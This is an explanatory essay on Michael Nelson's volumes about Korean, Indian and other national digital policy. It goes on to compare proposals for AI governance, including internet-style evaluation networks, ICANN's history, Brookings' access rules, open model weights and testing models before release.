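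In the third volume's opening chapter, Nelson distinguishes standards from standardization, following the standards specialist Carl Cargill. A standard specifies how devices or programs work together. Standardization is the wider process that determines which standards people adopt and how responsible organizations behave. Governments influence it through laws, research funding, public pressure and their own purchases.

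Nelson thinks politicians who demand a single standard usually need standardization instead. His favorite example is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework, which he had commented on for Cloudflare. It lists the problems an organization should deal with and leaves the choice of technology open. Korea's experience with its certificate supports this approach, because the government mandated one solution and millions of people were stuck with ActiveX long after better options existed.

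Korean companies have become more active in formal standards bodies as they have grown. According to the editors' summary of a chapter by Dasom Lee, Korea often used national standards in the past to protect its market. More recently, its companies have tried to influence international standards so they can be among the first to profit from them. Kenji Kushida finds that some of Japan's homegrown standards cut the domestic market off from global competition and made Japanese companies less competitive abroad. Japan now prefers to adopt international standards.

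### The four report cards

Nelson's opening chapter lists eleven difficult issues in digital policy, and the contributors used them to grade four countries. Nelson graded the United States, Kushida graded Japan, and Elina Noor of Carnegie graded Malaysia. Korea's grades combine those from Byoung-il Oh with assessments by contributors to the earlier volumes. An A means superior, B above average, C average, F failing and I incomplete.

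| Issue | Korea | United States | Japan | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the unconnected | A | A | A | A |
| Broadband competition | C, falling | B | A | B |
| Encryption | B | C | I | C |
| Cybersecurity of government systems | F | B | C | F |
| Cybersecurity of other systems | C, improving | A | C | C/F |
| Digital identity | C | C | B | I |
| Content moderation | C | C | C | C |
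| Data localization | B | A, falling | A | B |
| Data architecture | B | B | – | C/I |
| Data protection | B | I | – | I |
| Online copyright | – | C | – | B |
| Regulation of AI | C | – | – | – |
| Digital inclusion | – | – | – | C |

Feigenbaum and Nelson warn that the grades cannot show which country is doing better, because different people awarded them. The editors admit that Nelson was an easier grader than some of the others, particularly Oh. The table is still useful for finding each country's strengths and weaknesses. All four countries get an A for connecting people and only a C for content moderation, probably because it is easier to agree on building networks than on what people may post.

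Some grades are hard to reconcile with the text. Korea gets a failing grade for the security of its government systems, although the first volume reported that damaging attacks on its agencies were becoming rarer. Nelson gives American companies and nonprofit groups an A for cybersecurity and the government a B, but his opening chapter says that in many developed countries most commercial and nonprofit systems are in worse shape than government ones. The United States may be an exception, but the A is surprisingly generous.

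Nelson mainly recommends what he calls digital leadership, in which presidents and prime ministers make ministries choose between conflicting goals. For example, a government should not order companies to delete personal data quickly and then punish them for not having it when the police ask. He also wants policy to promote competition, innovation, transparency and empathy, and he still recommends the Clinton White House's motto for the internet, "First, do no harm." The motto is compatible with the call for strong leaders only if those leaders choose well, because a determined president can impose a bad mandate as well as end one.

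The volumes contain little about AI. The editors treat AI mainly as a reason to make more data available, since machine learning needs large amounts of it, and they mention the danger of deepfakes. In 2024 Nelson complained that Brussels and Washington were drafting AI laws while neglecting "far more fundamental policy issues". Oh added AI regulation to Korea's report card and gave both the government and industry a C.

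### Do other countries copy these models?

The chapters show convincingly that Korea and India make their own choices, but offer much less evidence that other countries follow them. Korea has often copied others. Nohyoung Park explains that it revised its privacy law in 2020 partly to match the European Union's, so that companies could transfer personal data from Europe more easily. In June 2021 the European Commission published a draft decision that Korea's data protection was adequate. Park remarks that the EU would in a sense be exporting its rules to Korea.

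This European influence supports the editors' argument, because the two-sphere theory leaves it out. *A Report Card for Korean Digital Leadership* (2024), the Carnegie Endowment's announcement of the third volume's launch event, names Brussels alongside Washington and Beijing as a place where people usually look for technology policy. But a country that borrows from Europe is not necessarily creating its own third way.

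Korea's identity systems would be difficult to export. Jang and Lim say the state-led technology suffered from "Galápagos syndrome", meaning it developed in isolation and did not work with foreign systems. Even the successful phone checks rely on a national registration number, which many countries don't have. India's systems have better prospects. India offers the software for its open data platform to other governments, and Matthan and Ramann report that the United States has considered adopting features of its payment system.

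The Korean policy with the most influence abroad may be one that Nelson opposes. On most of the internet, networks negotiate their own terms for exchanging traffic, and many exchange it for free. Since 2016 Korea has required the network that sends traffic to pay the one that receives it, a rule that favors the country's three largest internet providers. In the first volume's afterword, Kyung Sin Park and Nelson wrote that carrying data in Seoul typically cost eight to ten times as much as in London or Frankfurt. They attributed only part of the difference to the fees, and gave no Seoul price from before 2016 to show how large the effect was. Cloudflare, Nelson's former employer, benefits from cheap connections.

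Park and Nelson feared that other countries would copy the rule, and noted that an attempt in Indonesia had recently failed. Bad policies can spread as easily as good ones when powerful companies benefit. By 2024 Thierry Breton, the EU's commissioner for the internal market, was pushing for something similar. Korea was not the only source of the idea, which European phone companies had proposed in 2012 and regulators had rejected, but Korea had put it into practice.

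Writing its own rules also doesn't make a country technologically independent. Feigenbaum and Nelson point out that American or Chinese companies provide many of the cloud services that smaller businesses need. A government can regulate or block those services, but blocking them hurts its own companies if there is no local alternative.

The most serious problem for the third way is internet fragmentation, the splitting of the global internet into parts with different rules, access or technology. Nelson values an internet that lets a small start-up reach people in almost every country within months. In 2024 he warned that it could break into national "splinternets", and named India alongside China as a country that blocks hundreds of foreign apps and websites. Yet he and Feigenbaum also recommend studying India as one of their two main examples of the democratic alternative.

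Parsheera cites a count by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research group, which found that data localization requirements rose from 67 in 35 countries in 2017 to 144 in 62 countries in 2021. China had the most, followed by India. If every country develops its own approach to data, the internet could split into dozens of parts rather than two.

Feigenbaum and Nelson oppose creating a "World Data Organization" to prevent this, and would rather have existing international groups publicize good national policies and push back against bad ones. Trade agreements can do more, because they bind the countries that sign them, but governments insist on exceptions. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific trade pact that includes China and Korea, generally forbids members from requiring companies to keep their computers in the country. According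 to Nohyoung Park, a member can ignore this rule whenever it considers local storage necessary for its essential security, and the other members cannot challenge that decision.

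## What has he said about AI, and can internet governance serve as a model for it?

Nelson has published few opinions about AI. His most direct statement on AI law is his complaint in the 2024 Carnegie volume that policymakers in Brussels and Washington were drafting AI laws while neglecting more fundamental issues. He was objecting to their priorities, so someone could agree with him and still want AI laws.

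### A thin record

In October 2023 he gave an interview at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Kyoto. He discussed the future of AI by 2040, according to *IGF Kyoto 2023* from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. The center describes the subject but not his opinions. The clip runs 3 minutes and 18 seconds, and the center's *Michael. R. Nelson Videos* lists no other video of him.

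That same autumn, the center asked a larger group of experts about AI in 2040. *A New Age of Enlightenment?* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) reports the results, which come from invited experts and not a representative survey. Of the 328 people who took part, 166 gave written answers. More than half of the experts expected AI to do more harm than good to privacy, elections, human rights and equality of wealth, but more than half also expected mostly benefits for healthcare, transport and everyday work. Many were less afraid of AI escaping control than of what people would do with it. These answers don't show what Nelson himself thinks.

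The abstract of one talk Nelson gave at FWD50, a Canadian conference, lists machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI, with the internet and cloud computing as things that affect almost everything governments do. According to the abstract, agencies often disagree about how to use these technologies, a problem his idea of digital leadership is meant to solve. In another FWD50 talk, about digital technology in general, he planned to use scenarios to describe what could and should happen if people made the right policy decisions. His outlook sounds hopeful, but only on that condition.

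The most specific remark about AI that may be Nelson's is a question that an online participant named Michael Nelson sent to the IGF's main session on AI in June 2025. Digital Watch's *Main Session 2* (2025) gives no affiliation for him, but he is probably the same man, since Nelson once helped plan the forum's program. According to the moderator, who relayed the question, he said that finance and the military spend the most money on AI, yet "we know very little about their successes and failures." He asked about the speakers' hopes and fears for those two sectors.

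He did not learn much. Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's director of privacy policy, said she had no answer. Jovan Kurbalija, who runs the Diplo Foundation, a Geneva organization that trains diplomats, mentioned UN talks on autonomous weapons and the secretary-general's calls to ban them, but did not discuss finance.

The claim about spending came without figures, and it seems to leave out the technology companies that build the models. The point about secrecy is better, because banks and armies have strong reasons to hide their failures, and a regulator can't learn from failures it never hears about. If the question came from Nelson, he takes this risk seriously. Beyond that, the record is too thin to establish what regulation he favors, what he thinks of AI summits, UN plans or warnings of catastrophe, or whether he is an optimist about AI.

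### The argument for an internet-style network

Others have compared internet governance with AI governance in much more detail. Luca Belli, a law professor, said in the Internet Governance Forum's *Bridging Internet and AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025) that the forum's twenty years of debate about the internet should offer some lessons for AI. Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, has tried to identify those lessons.

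Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, responds to a call led by the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway, which more than 30 mostly European countries signed that September. The signatories want mandatory testing of the most advanced AI systems before release, as well as independent evaluation, common standards and incident reports. They also want to explore a new international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. Komaitis considers the testing essential but has doubts about the institution.

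His main concern is expertise. A few companies control most of the computing power, money and skilled people, and few outsiders can test an advanced model. Governments may therefore have to ask the companies they regulate for the evidence they need. Komaitis wants to build expertise in many countries and then connect it.

His best historical example is internet security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted large parts of the internet, and nobody coordinated the response. The CERT Coordination Center opened afterward to help with such incidents, but it never became a global security authority. Instead, networks, industries and countries set up their own response teams. In 1990 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) let them exchange information across borders, so a team that found a flaw in one network could warn thousands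 of others.

Komaitis thinks the AI safety and evaluation institutes that several governments have set up could grow into a similar network. They would need common test methods, so that they could compare a result from London with one from Nairobi. They would also need secure ways to share sensitive findings, accreditation to prove they could handle powerful systems, and controlled access to the models. Local institutes would find things distant ones miss. For example, a researcher in Nairobi may notice a problem with a local language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would not know to look for.

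The comparison works well for finding and publicizing problems, but less well for fixing them. A security team can usually disconnect or repair the machines it protects, but an institute in Nairobi has no control over a data center in California. The security teams also shared an interest in warning each other, because an attack on one network could spread to the rest, but an AI company may gain more by keeping a bad test result quiet. Komaitis recognizes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was, and he doesn't propose copying the internet's institutions. But that concentration makes his plan harder to carry out, because the institutes would depend on a few companies for access.

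### What ICANN's history adds

Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech, draws a more ambitious lesson from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names. He has followed and taken part in internet governance for decades, and his book *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* describes how ICANN became independent of the US government. Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever* summarizes his argument.

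The US government created ICANN in 1998 to replace an informal system run by technical researchers, which could not handle policy disputes. The Commerce Department kept oversight of ICANN. In 2014, under international pressure after Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance of the internet, the department announced it would give up this role. Opponents in the United States wanted the government to stay in charge and protect the internet from China, Russia and Iran. The Obama administration took two years to overcome them, and ICANN has operated without American oversight since 2016.

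Mueller thinks the result is clearly better than the alternatives. His evidence includes ICANN's refusal to remove Russian domain names from the internet after the invasion of Ukraine. A government-controlled body might have found it hard to refuse. He warns against assuming that states are the best guardians of AI, because they often weaponize technology or care more about surveillance than the public. He would rather explore multistakeholder arrangements, industry self-regulation or new transnational bodies.

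But ICANN is an odd example of doing without the state, because a government founded it, supervised it for 18 years and chose when to stop. Mueller also acknowledges that ICANN makes policy slowly, that it was late to respond to Europe's privacy law, and that the attempted sale of the .org registry raised questions about whom it answers to. He isn't sure the achievement can be repeated, since he wonders whether it was the "last gasp" of a period of globalization.

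At the 2025 IGF session, Jhalak Kakkar, who runs the Centre for Communication Governance in New Delhi, responded to the idea of self-regulation by saying that industries have a 150-year record of regulating themselves poorly and that companies often fail to disclose harms they can already see. She added that fifteen years ago, few people expected social media to harm children in the ways it has. She warned that if outsiders don't examine AI systems from the start, some of the damage will become visible only in five or ten years.

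Kakkar and Mueller worry about different abuses, and each has a fair reply to the other. Mueller can point to governments that would use control of AI to spy on their citizens. Kakkar can reply that Mueller hasn't explained why companies would tell the public about dangers that cost money to fix. Her solution includes affected communities and civil society as well as regulators, so she isn't asking for governments to decide alone.

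### The rules behind the open internet

Both sides in that argument need an accurate account of how the internet was governed. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) argues that the early internet benefited from government decisions that had stopped the owners of older infrastructure from closing it to newcomers. By that account, the many people who remember the early internet as a success for light regulation, and conclude that AI should have the same, have the history wrong.

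The article gives several examples. A 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T open its patents to other companies. In 1969 IBM began selling software separately from its computers, which gave independent software companies a market. The telephone network had to carry other people's traffic on equal terms, so researchers could link their computers over existing lines. Public money paid for much of the early development.

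This is a serious objection to using the Clinton administration's hands-off principles as a precedent for AI. Those principles came after decades of public funding and rules on access, and internet companies benefited from both. The objection also applies to the motto Nelson still recommends, "First, do no harm", if people take it to mean that governments should wait. However, the policy of that decade was less hands-off than its slogans, since the Global Information Infrastructure plan he worked on included open access.

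AI infrastructure has new owners. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) describes four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A company that owns a model and sells applications can charge rival developers more, give them worse access or make its own product the default. The argument is a little more credible because rules against these practices would restrict Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all donate to Brookings.

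Brookings proposes two steps, both overseen by an independent expert agency. The first would require companies to offer computing power and models to others on fair and equal terms. The second would govern the effects through safety evaluations, audits, consumer protection and antitrust enforcement. Brookings puts access first because, it argues, nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test.

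But a government could require a company to let inspectors test a model without requiring it to sell that model to a rival. Opening a dangerous model to more customers before anyone had tested it could also increase the danger.

The history of telecommunications is another reason for caution. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to create competition by opening up the old monopolies, and the Federal Communications Commission carried out more than 100 rulemakings and other actions under it. Nelson worked there for part of that period. Big companies won anyway, as Brookings admits. Much of the old AT&T, which an antitrust case had broken apart, came back together through mergers, and local cable operators merged into a couple of national companies. Access rules may have been necessary for the internet to grow, but they did not keep the market competitive for long.

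### No shared root

Another difference, a technical one, weakens the ICANN comparison the most. Every computer that looks up a web address relies on the root, the master list at the top of the domain name system. If two groups kept conflicting lists, the same address could lead to two different sites. Other roots exist, but hardly anyone uses them, because a site registered there is invisible to people who haven't changed their computer's settings. ICANN has power because almost everyone needs the same list.

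AI has no equivalent of the internet's root, and two models can work well without agreeing on anything. Chris McElroy, who took part in several internet governance working groups, raised this point in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* and asked whether the lack of a root makes AI easier or harder to govern.

Mark Datysgeld, replying to Nelson in February 2026, argued that open models make AI hard to control from any one place. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine what it does. Once a company publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can copy the model, retrain it and ignore policies they dislike. Datysgeld wrote that open models could already do a wide range of legal and illegal tasks on an ordinary consumer graphics card. Governments can restrict the supply of chips, the large platforms and their own purchases,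 but in his view those restrictions mostly determine who can operate at scale through official channels.

He is right about models that are already public, since nobody can find and delete every copy. His argument is much weaker for an unreleased frontier model. Regulators can find the weights, because the developer usually has the only copies, and they can find the enormous amount of computing power needed to train the next version.

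The lack of a root also has an advantage, because if AI has no central list, no company or government can capture it. McElroy is bitter about ICANN, which he accuses of taking domain endings that other people had created and offering them to anyone who could pay about $180,000 to apply. Datysgeld answered that a single root makes such a takeover possible.

Some people would like to create shared standards for AI. Kurbalija suggested at the 2025 session that standards for weights could let people move what they have taught one company's system to another company's. That would help customers, but the companies have little reason to agree. A network has to follow internet protocols to exchange data with anyone, whereas an AI model that ignores a safety standard still works and may be cheaper to build.

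This objection applies less to Komaitis's proposal than to Mueller's. The security teams in FIRST never controlled a root either, and they cooperated because they needed each other's information. AI institutes could do the same, but they could not force a developer to act on their findings.

### Testing one system before release

To see how these proposals differ, suppose an American company plans to release a new model next month, and its own tests suggest that the model could help an amateur break into corporate networks.

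Under Komaitis's approach, accredited institutes in several countries would get controlled access to a model and test it with common methods. A team in London might measure the model's hacking skills while a team in Nairobi checked whether its safeguards worked in Swahili. The teams would share their results through secure channels. The public would probably get a summary, because a full account of how the model broke into a network would also help criminals break into one.

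The institutes could not stop the release. Komaitis leaves rules and accountability to governments, so a government would need a law that let it act on the results. The American government would have the most power over this company. Other governments could keep the product out of their own markets if their laws allowed it. If the American government did nothing, the company would still release the model, despite the network's excellent evidence.

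An expert agency of the kind Brookings proposes would have more authority inside the country. It could insist on access, oversee the tests and see the results itself. But the proposal does not explicitly give it the power to block a release, and it puts safety evaluation in the second step. The first step is subject to national security and safety protections. Applying that exception to the hacking model would require testing it before outside developers got access, so at least some of the second step would have to come first.

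The two approaches are compatible. An agency could have the legal power to delay a release and use the institutes for evidence independent of the company. Other countries would still depend on the agency's decision, and the arrangement would concentrate power in the way Mueller fears.

Timing is especially important if the company intends to publish the weights, because it cannot reverse the release. If a model runs only on the company's own computers, it can add safeguards later or switch the model off. Claybaugh told the 2025 session that Meta tests its open models before releasing them but cannot see how people use them afterward.

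International bodies are still far from being able to make that decision. The Finnish and Norwegian call asks for mandatory tests, but the institution it suggests exploring would convene governments when a model crossed a threshold, and they would still have to agree on what to do. The UN's Global Digital Compact calls for a policy dialogue on AI and a scientific panel, which would resemble the IGF more than a regulator.

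The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, has gone further with a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law that is legally binding on the countries that join it. A participant from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for the treaty, told the session that it had 42 signatories, some of them outside Europe.

A test before release would also miss systems that are never released, such as a model that a bank can train for its own trading or one that an army can build to choose targets. Michael Nelson's question mentions both sectors, and they are probably where outside evaluators would find it hardest to get access.
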